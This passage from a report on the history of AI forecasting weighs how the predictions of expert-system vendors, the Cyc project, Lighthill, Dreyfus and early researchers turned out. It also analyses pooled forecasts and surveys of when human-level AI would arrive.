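About a third of the 1987 expert systems in Gill's survey were still in use in 1992. Most of the others were abandoned because users did not accept them, the developers left, the company's priorities changed, or nobody managed the handover from development to maintenance. Bad answers and a failure to save money were less common reasons. Gill calls the main causes managerial, but some look technical too, since a program whose rules need constant changes is harder than most to keep running after its developers leave. It's also hard to say how bad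 this survival rate is without knowing how many ordinary business programs of 1987 were still in use in 1992. The survey does refute forecasts that expert systems would preserve a specialist's knowledge after the specialist had gone, at least for the many systems that fell out of use when their developers left.

Other estimates of use vary with the question asked. The Commerce Department estimated that 70–80% of the 500 largest American companies used AI "to varying degrees". A survey of British organisations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that expert systems were used very little, and mostly for routine jobs. Estimates differ even for a single company, the chemical maker Du Pont. Russell and Norvig credit it with 100 systems in use and 500 in development, while Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported 200 in use and 2,000 expected by 1990.

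Vendors had also hoped that specialists would write the rules themselves, without programmers. In a survey by INPUT (1989), 95% of respondents said that no end users built or changed their expert systems, and INPUT called the idea a "fiction". Only 43% of the applications were in production, and the rest were still in development.

### The insiders' warnings

Several leading researchers had expected trouble. At the American AI association's 1984 conference in Austin, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the author of R1) chaired a panel on what would happen if expectations were too high. He described a worst case in which, five years later, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme collapses, Japan gives up, every start-up fails, funding disappears and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. In the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he said that "some" called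 this the "AI Winter". People often credit the panel with coining the term, but his words suggest that it was already in use.

McDermott thought the worst case unlikely, so scoring it as his forecast would be unfair. The worst case was due in 1989 and mostly didn't happen. Many start-ups failed but others survived, Japan's project ran its full course, and American research funding stayed at just over $200 million a year in the early 1990s. The renaming it described did happen to some extent. Harmon observed in 1990 that "expert systems" was giving way to "knowledge-based systems", and the Commerce Department preferred the newer term.

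Roger Schank, also of Yale, warned that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and that executives would complain to the government when the groups produced nothing. He also admitted that his colleague Eugene Charniak had been right to tell him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank now thought what he had expected to do in ten years might take more than fifty.

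Ron Ohlander of DARPA made the most accurate forecast of the panel. He expected a shake-out among makers of AI machines and expert-system companies in the "not too distant future", with enough successes to keep the government interested. The shake-out came in 1987 and 1988. John McDermott, who wrote R1, doubted that disappointed customers would turn away from AI. When someone in the audience asked for successes other than R1, he named a few but conceded that he didn't know how much their owners used them. He correctly expected the list to be much longer in a few years. By early 1990 Harmon counted several hundred sizeable systems at work.

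At the same conference, Marvin Minsky criticized the science, calling AI "shockingly deficient" in theories of how machines learn, as INPUT reported to its customers. In a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, he and Schank argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. The article predicted that systems that routinely beat human experts would be much rarer than the publicity suggested. That forecast, which buyers of a market report could read the following year, proved correct.

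### Cyc's plan to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat, whose program AM had proposed mathematical conjectures in the 1970s, agreed that expert systems were too brittle. He liked to say that a program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a description of his rusty old car, would conclude that it had measles. The program had no rule that cars don't catch diseases. INPUT made the same point in 1985, writing that expert systems can't detect when a problem falls outside their knowledge.

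In *AI Magazine* in 1986, Lenat and two colleagues argued that machine learning and language understanding had each failed to grow beyond small demonstrations because the programs knew too little to begin with. To learn something new, a program has to connect it with what it already knows. They proposed that people enter everyday facts and rules by hand, in a formal language based on logic, until the program knew enough to understand ordinary text. After that it would learn mainly by reading. Each page would help it understand the next, so its knowledge would grow faster than people could add to it by hand. They expected the switch to reading in the mid-1990s.

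This was close to the "universal encyclopedia" that Bar-Hillel had dismissed in 1960. Lenat answered that people did not need to write everything down because the program could infer much of it. One of his stories shows how hard that inference was. Cyc's knowledge base stated that people have no electrical parts. The program then received the information that Fred was shaving with an electric razor. It treated Fred and the razor as one object and generated a question about whether he was still a person while he shaved.

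In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Much later he recalled that, before the project began, he, Minsky, Newell and others had estimated 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. The larger estimate is closer to what happened, but the 1986 one is better to score because he published it at the time.

| | Forecast of 1986 | By 1995 | By the 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or assertions | 250,000 | about 1 million | about 30 million |
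| Person-years | 350 | about 100 | about 2,000 |
| Learns mainly by reading | mid-1990s | no | no |

The 1995 figures are Lenat's own. The latest ones come from Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, which also puts its cost at about $200 million. An "assertion" can be a single fact, so it may be a smaller unit than what Lenat meant by a "rule" in 1986.

By 1995, Cyc had four times the planned number of entries and had used less than a third of the planned labour, but it still could not learn by reading, which was the purpose of the entries. If the turning point was due in 1995, it is at least 31 years late, and the time ratio, counted from the start of the project in 1984, is at least 3.8. Cycorp, which took over the project from MCC, later had Cyc look for new facts on the web, but people still had to check them.

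#### Pratt's visit

Outsiders rarely got to test Cyc, but Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, did so in April 1994. In one demonstration, Cyc searched a small set of captioned photographs for someone relaxing. It found men in swimwear with surfboards, using common sense to make the connection because the caption did not mention relaxing. But Cyc could not handle most of the roughly one hundred everyday questions Pratt had prepared, and he found gaps in its knowledge of things as ordinary as food and the sky.

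One afternoon's visit is weak evidence about a system with a million assertions, and the developers chose the photographs, just as Harpy's developers had chosen the sentences it could recognize. Still, Pratt's questions test common sense better than a count of entries does, because a person with common sense could have answered them without preparation. Cycorp never published results on a standard test that would let anyone measure Cyc's improvement since then.

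#### The case for Cyc

The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to turn researchers' questions about heart patients into database searches, American intelligence agencies paid for a knowledge base on terrorism, and Cycorp built a mathematics tutor that children learn from by teaching it. Cycorp stayed in business for decades, longer than most of the expert-system companies of the 1980s. But these were specialist applications, and each needed its own experts and rules, work that Cyc's common-sense knowledge was supposed to make unnecessary.

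Lenat still defended the approach in a paper he wrote with the psychologist Gary Marcus, released shortly before Lenat died in August 2023. He argued that large language models make things up and can't reliably explain their answers, whereas Cyc can list every step and source behind a conclusion. He proposed using Cyc to check what a language model writes. This is a sensible idea that doesn't depend on Cyc ever learning by reading, but it does require translating the model's loose English into exact logic, which is much of what Cyc could not do for itself.

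Defenders can also say that $200 million over forty years is about $5 million a year, less than a tenth of MCC's annual spending in the mid-1980s, and that Cyc was therefore a cheap test of an idea somebody had to try. Liu is sympathetic to Lenat but concludes that Cyc failed, and notes that Lenat kept announcing a breakthrough that never came.

The strongest evidence against the 1986 argument comes from language models, which learned a great deal of everyday knowledge by reading, without anyone first typing in a million facts. Lenat correctly predicted that machines would learn by reading, but he was wrong about what a program needed before it could start. His error was expensive to discover because the plan let him answer every disappointing test by saying that Cyc did not know enough yet.

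## Scoring the sceptics Lighthill and Dreyfus by the same rules

Cyc's difficulties fit what the two best-known critics of AI, the British mathematician James Lighthill and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, had written years earlier. Both had said that programs relying on hand-written knowledge would work only in narrow areas.

A critic of AI may mean that present methods don't work, that they won't work on larger problems, or that no machine will ever do the job. The first claim can be scored against the methods that existed when it was made. The second is wrong only if those same methods later succeed on larger problems, so a different method's success doesn't refute it. The third is wrong if any machine succeeds by any method. Sceptics get too much credit when people treat the failure of one method as proof that machines can't do a task, and too little when people count a success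 fifty years later against a claim about the programs of the day.

### Lighthill's survey

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, was getting more and more grant requests from AI researchers. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid flow, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill finished in July 1972 and the council published his survey in 1973. He described himself as a lay person who had spent two months on the subject. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that he had charged for 39 days' work.

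In the survey, reproduced in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at specific jobs such as reading handwriting or translating. Category C was the study of the nervous system with computer models. Category B, which stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", covered programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, such as playing chess or moving blocks on a table. Lighthill thought the main reason to do this work was that it might help the other two categories, but he concluded that it was failing to do so. He also doubted that AI was a single field.

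Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, which he thought affected programs that reason from stored facts as well as those that play games. Suppose a program looks for a chain of five facts that proves something, and tries every fact it knows at each step. With 10 facts there are 10⁵, or 100,000, chains to try. With 100 facts there are 10¹⁰, which is 100,000 times as many. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about four times as many facts, because 4⁵ is roughly 1,000. This is why he thought faster computers would not fix the general theorem provers of the 1960s.

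The programs that worked avoided most of the search by using heuristics. Lighthill argued that these heuristics came from people, who had to put a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject into a program for it to perform well. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

He also considered the strongest evidence against his view, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could discuss an imaginary table of blocks in ordinary English. Lighthill called Winograd's thesis a triumph, but pointed out that a large computer could only just hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from working on a much wider subject.

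### Lighthill's judgements at three dates

Lighthill's forecasts covered the 25 years to 1997, and he refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. The table scores his main judgements ten years after publication, in 1997 and now.

| Judgement of 1972 | 1983 | 1997 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general system will learn over a large body of knowledge before 2000 | holding | holding | right |
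| Robots have "negligible hope" of approaching human hand-eye skill | holding | holding | holding |
| Reading handwriting is "completely out of reach" | holding | wrong | wrong |
| Programs can learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary | doubtful | wrong | wrong |
| Prospects are poor for versatile, commercially valuable translation | holding | doubtful | wrong |
| In chess, a computer's speed need not be decisive | holding | wrong | wrong |
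| AI will split into separate fields by 1997 | too early | partly right | reversed |

His most important judgement was about general systems, and he presented it as the usual conclusion of people who had studied the research. He limited the claim to the twentieth century, which ended without such a system. Language models that learn from a large part of the written record came about twenty years later, so their success does not count against him.

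Lighthill did much better on this question than the optimists who wrote to him. Some "able and respected scientists" had told him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. If neither had happened by 2026, the first date was at least 37 years too early (a time ratio of at least 3.2) and the second at least 26 years too early (at least 1.9). They described these as possibilities, though, not as firm forecasts.

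Lighthill's record on specific skills is worse. By 1997 American banks were using a neural network to read handwritten amounts on cheques. Harpy and Sphinx had both recognised far more than the ten digits he gave as an example of a feasible spoken vocabulary, though Harpy needed training for each speaker. His argument was about programs that search through combinations of facts or rules, and backpropagation does not search this way.

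Lighthill saw some value in neural networks, but as models of the brain and not as a way to read cheques. He put them in category C and wrote that their more speculative theorists had a real role to play.

On chess, he mostly described the programs of 1972, which played like experienced club players and lost easily to masters. That was accurate, and Belle's master rating in 1983 doesn't contradict it. He also argued that a computer's speed might not be enough to beat a strong player's judgement, and Deep Blue later showed that it could be. But he was right that people supplied most of the chess knowledge in such programs, and that stayed true until programs like AlphaZero.

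Lighthill's forecast that AI would split into separate fields is the hardest to score. By 1997 researchers in vision, speech and language had their own conferences and methods, and expert systems had worked best on narrow tasks, as he expected. But AI kept its name and its general conferences. After 2012 the same kinds of neural network spread through vision, speech and translation and brought the fields back together. When Lighthill said in a 1986 interview that AI had developed "very much as I forecast", he had a good case.

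### The replies and the television debate

The council printed several replies with the survey. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, said the B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find general principles of intelligent behaviour and had produced most of the field's new ideas. He thought Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever cope with large bodies of knowledge was almost "an act of faith", because nobody could yet know whether they would.

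McCarthy made a similar objection in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He wrote that the three categories left no room for the main scientific aim of AI, which was to study problem solving in itself, whether by animals, people or machines. The objection is strong because Lighthill had defined category B as work without a direct purpose of its own and then criticised it for contributing too little to the other two categories.

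McCarthy also replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. That corrects Lighthill's history but doesn't show that researchers could overcome the problem. McCarthy had a better answer to Lighthill's praise for an automatic aircraft landing system that used no AI. He pointed out that the system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, whereas landing on a dirt strip with cows on it, or driving a car in ordinary surroundings, would need AI techniques that were "not nearly ready". For cars, that remained true for more than thirty years.

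McCarthy conceded a good deal too. He complained that many researchers programmed a computer to do something new and wrote a paper saying so, without explaining which mechanisms had made it work. He admitted that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed because the schemes were less general than they believed. He also mentioned that he would lose £250, his half of the bet with Levy, if chess programs did not improve enough by 1978.

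In June 1973 Lighthill debated Donald Michie, Richard Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC televised the debate. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), a page from an Edinburgh AI institute, has the recording. The programme's description, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, refers to predictions that robots would match or outdo people over a wide range of activities by 2000. No robot did so by then, so Lighthill was right about 2000. If "mirage" means that nobody will ever build such a robot, the claim is still unresolved.

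### What happened to British funding

Michie led the Edinburgh group that had most to lose. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) reports that the council had already endorsed its own computing committee's review, which recommended more support for machine intelligence, and that Flowers had commissioned Lighthill separately. When Lighthill visited in 1972, he asked to see the group's robot, FREDDY, but did not want to see it run or hear the project's leaders explain it. The council ended the FREDDY project in February 1973, two months before it published the survey. According to Michie, the loss of funding then drove many trained researchers abroad.

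Lighthill's report harmed Michie himself, but other accounts also describe a large effect. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Chilton Computing reports that British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, until the discussions that led to the Alvey programme. Even then, Michie says, officials avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and spoke of "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

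The Edinburgh group also had internal problems. Bushell describes quarrels over administration and access to computers, and Gregory had left in 1970. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the group's senior scientists, sided with Lighthill because he valued AI mainly as a way to understand the mind. Lighthill later claimed that the reorganisation after his survey helped AI flourish at Edinburgh.

The loss of funding raises the question of whether Lighthill's forecasts were self-fulfilling. Martin Lam, writing in the same journal as Michie, argued that they could not have been, because most AI research took place outside Britain. Michie answered that this was no comfort to British researchers. Both have a point. Lighthill's technical judgements got a fair test, because American and Japanese researchers kept working on robots and language. But he had also forecast that category B would lose prestige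 and then money, and in Britain his survey helped to bring that about. He had named automated factory assembly as one of the most promising applications, yet FREDDY's builders were working on a robot that could assemble toys from a heap of parts.

Agar reinterprets the survey as an argument about what science is for. Throughout his career, Lighthill believed that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and Category B was almost certain to do badly by that standard. The council had also indicated to him early on what direction it expected. Agar found that Michie had divided the field in nearly the same way in a report to the council in the 1960s, with two main areas and a bridge between them. A scorer should therefore score only Lighthill's forecasts, because his opinion about which research deserved money has no outcome to check.

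### Dreyfus and the digital computer

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He observed that work on games, translation and problem solving had started well and then stalled, and he expected this to continue because the programs did not work the way people think. He argued that people notice which part of a chess board matters before calculating any moves, use the situation to work out an ambiguous remark, and see which parts of a problem are essential. Programs had to count out the possible moves and needed a rule for each ambiguous case, and programmers had to choose the essential parts of a problem for them.

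In the book he added that researchers were assuming, without evidence, that all knowledge could be written down as separate facts and rules. He thought much of what people know comes from having a body, having needs and being used to their surroundings, and that nobody could type that knowledge into a computer.

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and recalled that a ten-year-old had beaten one. In 1967 he famously lost to MIT's chess program Mac Hack. Opponents treated the defeat as a refutation, as if he had predicted that no computer would ever play well. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of the time. His wording supports him, so the statement should be scored as a claim about 1965, which was roughly true then but out of date within two years.

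Dreyfus's explanation did imply a limit, though, since he thought counting out moves could not replace seeing what matters. Deep Blue refuted that in 1997, but AlphaZero, which learned which positions were worth examining, is better evidence for his account of how strong players think.

Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors until he read the 1965 paper, and then judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He warns that he read it knowing what happened next. The 2014 case study by Armstrong and colleagues is also favourable to Dreyfus, and Muehlhauser groups it with histories that describe him as right on many points but prone to overstatement and needlessly hostile. Other histories, such as Pamela McCorduck's, left Muehlhauser with the impression that Dreyfus argued badly and knew little about AI. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers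 mostly ignored the paper and that those who responded often misrepresented it.

Most of the disagreement is about which claim to score. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", though Muehlhauser thinks the context shows that he meant one programmed with symbolic methods. Dreyfus was right about how symbolic programs performed in 1965 and that they would fail to scale, and Cyc was an expensive test of the second claim. If he meant digital computers in general, he was wrong, because they have been able to name the objects in photographs since 2012 and work out what most ambiguous pronouns refer to since 2019.

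Dreyfus's defenders can say that these programs succeeded because nobody wrote down the rules, which is in effect what he had recommended. That is a good defence of his criticism of symbolic AI, but not of his view of what has to replace the rules, because language models learned to handle ambiguous sentences without a body or needs. His argument about the body fits household robots better, although a shortage of training data explains their slow progress at least as well.

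### What a careful listener could have known in 1961

Both critics wrote after the boldest forecasts, which leaves open whether anybody could have seen the problems earlier. The best evidence is the 1961 panel where Minsky offered his bets on the IBM 704. Muehlhauser quotes it at length.

John Pierce said he was not an expert on computers and described the limits of the programs of the time. McCarthy told him his picture was "almost completely false" because it was static and relied on methods that were already going out of date. Pierce replied he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy point by point. Minsky then said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas.

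Claude Shannon took a position between them. He agreed that a computer could in principle imitate any machine, including a brain, but said that the imitation might be very slow and that somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do. The need for an exact description challenges the assumption behind the Dartmouth proposal. Shannon also noted that long calculations were easy for computers, while pattern recognition, judgement and insight were hard. He suggested that recognising patterns and translating might need a machine in which groups of parts did the work together and no single part had a describable job. That is a fair description of a neural network, although today's networks run on digital chips, not on the new kind of computer he had in mind.

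Minsky's bet that a 704 could read printed letters faster than a person was fairly reasonable. The machine could run up to 40,000 instructions a second. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 20 letters a second, so the computer would have had about 2,000 instructions for each letter. That might be enough to compare a clean letter in one known typeface with 26 stored patterns. His bet on handwriting looks much worse. The network that read bank cheques in the 1990s needed about 400,000 multiplications and additions per character. At 12,000 additions a second, the additions alone would have taken the 704 more than half a minute. A method that needs less computation may exist, so the bet is not strictly lost.

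The librarian Mortimer Taube, an early sceptic, argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem, which Lucas also used, ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found this unconvincing because Taube never explained why the theorem would not also rule out intelligent brains. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

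There was also a cautious forecast with a date by then. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking or problem solving on their own before 1980. Simon predicted in the same year that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980. The Air Force estimate proved correct. DART, the program that scheduled transport for the Gulf War, came in 1991.

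## Pooling many forecasts of human-level AI

In the same year, Simon and the Air Force study group made opposite forecasts for 1980, so a writer can make the early forecasters look foolish or wise by choosing which one to quote. Pooling many forecasts guards against this if the collectors search widely and classify the forecasts correctly. The best-known pool has problems with both its search and its classification.

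### How 257 statements became 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 statements about the future of AI from the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong and Sotala judged that 95 of them gave a time for human-level AI. The other 162 included claims that AI was impossible. Those claims have no date to compare, so the pool leaves out the firmest sceptics.

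Armstrong then reduced each forecast to one year, using the conventions for ranges and 50% dates described at the start of this report. "Between 2020 and 2045", for example, becomes 2032. For a survey, he used the median expert's date, so a poll of dozens of people counted as one forecast.

His rules can place statements far apart in time even when they probably mean nearly the same thing. If "in about 100 years" counts as a date and "within about 100 years" counts as a range, the two end up 50 years apart.

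In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong released the spreadsheet and asked readers to choose their own dates using a copy that omitted his. He no longer stood by one entry, his 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207.

### Clustering and life expectancy

Many of the 95 forecasts were fifty years apart, and seven gave dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala used the full set to test two popular ideas about how people choose a date.

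One idea is that forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away. Such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant, but nobody can prove it wrong until late in the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 "expert" forecasts (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). They suspected that both groups chose dates in the same way, which would mean that expertise added nothing.

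The groups are too small to support much of that. At this size, a conventional statistical test would miss a true gap of 20 percentage points between experts and non-experts about half the time.

The other idea is the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that forecasters expect AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been scattered evenly over the 30 years before and after each expected death, about 18% would have fallen that close.

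Forecasters' ages give a better test of the law. If it were true, a forecaster of 60 would expect AI about thirty years sooner than one of 30, so age and horizon would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, in an edited version of the data.

### The column that did not record expertise

AI Impacts, a research project on when advanced AI might arrive, also discovered that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for expertise, but it did have one for the kind of argument behind each forecast, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The number of forecasts labeled "expert authority", 62, matched the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the number of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed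 that they had made a mistake.

"Expert authority" apparently meant that a forecast relied only on an expert's judgement, whether the expert was the forecaster or someone the forecaster had consulted. An AI researcher who gave reasons for his date could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Darrach, who wrote the disputed *Life* article, was among the "experts", while Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was among the "non-experts". Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups.

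About ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, and another 30 or so were doubtful for other reasons. The labels therefore matched real expertise too loosely to support a conclusion about experts.

Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by type of forecaster, using AI Impacts' classification. Its "AGI researchers" are people who work directly on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

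| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but he warned that the data were very sparse. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, so the 54% probably represents seven people. The 10-to-25-year band is also wider than the original one. Among ordinary AI researchers, it contains barely a quarter of the forecasts, only slightly more than the share that put human-level AI over 75 years away.

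In forecasts made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. People who think human-level AI is close have more reason to work on it directly, so the gap may reflect who goes into AGI research rather than what they learn there.

The correction removes the evidence that experts forecast no better than other people, but it does not show that they forecast better. AI Impacts said that it had no time to repeat the analysis with everyone properly classified.

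### The edited set of 65

AI Impacts also cut the pool from 95 forecasts to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates, statements that were not about general AI, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and some entries that the collectors seemed to have gathered in a biased way. It added a few forecasts that the collectors had missed.

AI Impacts recorded up to two dates for each forecast. The first was the earliest year by which the forecast implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and the second was the latest year by which it implied that human-level AI was less likely than not. The forecast "AI will not be here by 2080" supplies only the second date. The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second.

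The correlation between the year of a forecast and its horizon was 0.13, based on the "more likely than not" dates. The year therefore explains less than 2% of the variation in horizons. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so the data can hardly show a trend over half a century.

Six forecasts dated from before 1980, and all six had horizons below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of this would be

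(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

That is suggestive, but the calculation treats six people as independent coin tosses. Early AI researchers met at the same conferences and read each other's papers, so they probably influenced one another. It would also be easy to choose 1980 as the dividing line after seeing where the short horizons stopped.

### Why failed forecasts look short

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the horizons of the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed looked much like those of the whole pool. They inferred that recent forecasts probably contained the same errors as the failed ones.

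AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this inference doesn't work. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, forecasters were evenly split between predicting human-level AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that it had not appeared by the end of 2010.

| Year of forecast | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
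| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, open | 2030, open |

The nine forecasts have an average horizon of 20 years. The six that had failed average

(10 + 20 + 30 + 10 + 20 + 10) ÷ 6 ≈ 16.7 years

The failed forecasts in this example are shorter only because the target dates of the longer ones had not yet passed, not because anyone's optimism changed. A scorer who studies only failed forecasts will therefore conclude that people expected AI sooner than they did.

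The 15 failed forecasts should therefore have had shorter horizons, on average, than the whole pool. The two would match only if newer forecasters gave shorter horizons than older ones did. In the example, the failed forecasts with horizons of ten, twenty and thirty years are in the ratio 3:2:1. The whole pool would have that ratio if forecasters in 2010 added six horizons of ten years, three of twenty and none of thirty, which average 13.3 years.

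But a direct comparison shows no such shift. The share of forecasters expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between those who wrote before 2000 and those who wrote later, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. The direct comparison deserves more weight, because the match between failed forecasts and the pool was a visual impression based on 15 cases.

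### When a constant horizon makes sense

AI Impacts points out that a reasonable person could still expect human-level AI to be the same number of years away after time has passed. A horizon that never gets shorter is therefore not proof that forecasters are making dates up, though people often mock it as such.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 3.5% chance of human-level AI arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.965ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 19.5 years, so in 1990 the forecaster's median date is about 2010. If it still hasn't arrived by 2000, the yearly chance is still 3.5%, and the median date moves to about 2020 even though the forecaster has not changed their mind or made a mistake in reasoning.

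This works only if the forecaster is sure of the 3.5%. Someone who had held that view since the Dartmouth workshop would have given only an 8% chance (0.965⁷⁰) to seventy years without success. A less certain forecaster should lower the estimated yearly chance as years pass without success. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely, the median wait after *n* years without success is *n* + 1 years, or 21 years after twenty and 71 years after seventy. This forecaster would need other evidence, such as visible progress in AI, to keep saying "twenty years".

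### What surveys found

Surveys include researchers who never published a predicted date. The earliest known survey, from 1972, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Michie reported the results the following year, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Respondents estimated how long it would be before a computer showed intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50.

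*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the answers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Respondents also seem to have had only five options: 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have chosen 50.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, concludes that the researchers in Michie's 1972 poll were no more optimistic than their successors. Their median forecast was 50 years, whereas later surveys mostly gave 30 to 40. The poll also has 63 answers, far more than the six early forecasts in the edited pool. But by 1972 researchers had seen the ALPAC report and the failure of the chess forecast, so the poll doesn't show what they had expected in 1957.

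Very few people would say that a machine had adult human intelligence by 2022, so the respondents who answered "more than 50 years" were right. Forecasts of 20 years or less had already failed by 1992.

Dartmouth held a conference in 2006 for the fiftieth anniversary of its 1956 AI workshop. The organisers used electronic voting devices to ask attendees when, at the earliest, machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", a phrase close to the workshop's original conjecture. Of 123 people, 50 said more than fifty years, 50 said never, and three said 11 to 25 years.

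In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among the 170 people who responded, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040. The median was also 2040 among the 72 respondents who had taken part in AGI conferences, but it was 2050 among the 29 from a list of the most-cited AI authors.

In their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report the medians of later surveys that Grace led. The table shows all the surveys together.

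| Survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 poll | 2022 | 50 |
| Dartmouth, 2006 | after 2056 | more than 50 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | about 27 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The surveys used different definitions, and Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Even so, only the 2023 survey has a median between 15 and 25 years ahead.

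#### Surveys and public statements

AI Impacts compared six surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people, splitting one survey into AI researchers and AGI researchers. In about half the comparisons, the survey dates were later, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In the others, the dates were roughly the same. Overall, AI Impacts estimates that surveys give dates about a decade later than public statements do.

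One likely reason is that people with surprising views are keener to publish them, while surveys also reach people with nothing exciting to say. Moore's speech researchers, for example, agreed not to publish their pessimistic answers in 1997. The comparison is rough because the groups don't match exactly. Public statements may also give later dates than those by which the speakers think AI is more likely than not, which would make the true gap larger.

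### Who is in the sample

Muehlhauser, who had helped commission the original collection, later criticised it for drawing on too few groups of people. He sorted the 65 forecasts in the edited pool into 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others.

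These counts add up to 75, not 65. There are probably 19 "others", because Muehlhauser says the three named groups make up about 70% of the forecasts, and their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75. The version published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has the same counts.

The slip doesn't weaken his criticism. The collectors worked for the institute that had created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of the institute's founders also belonged to the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors with contacts in machine learning would have found quite different forecasts.

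This particularly affects the clustering claim, because more than a third of the edited pool consists of answers to much the same questions, given within two years of each other. If those respondents mostly expected AI around 2030, a graph of horizons would show a bump at about twenty years. The bump would reflect what one community thought in 2011 and would not be evidence that forecasters in every decade choose twenty years.

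### How the clustering claim survived

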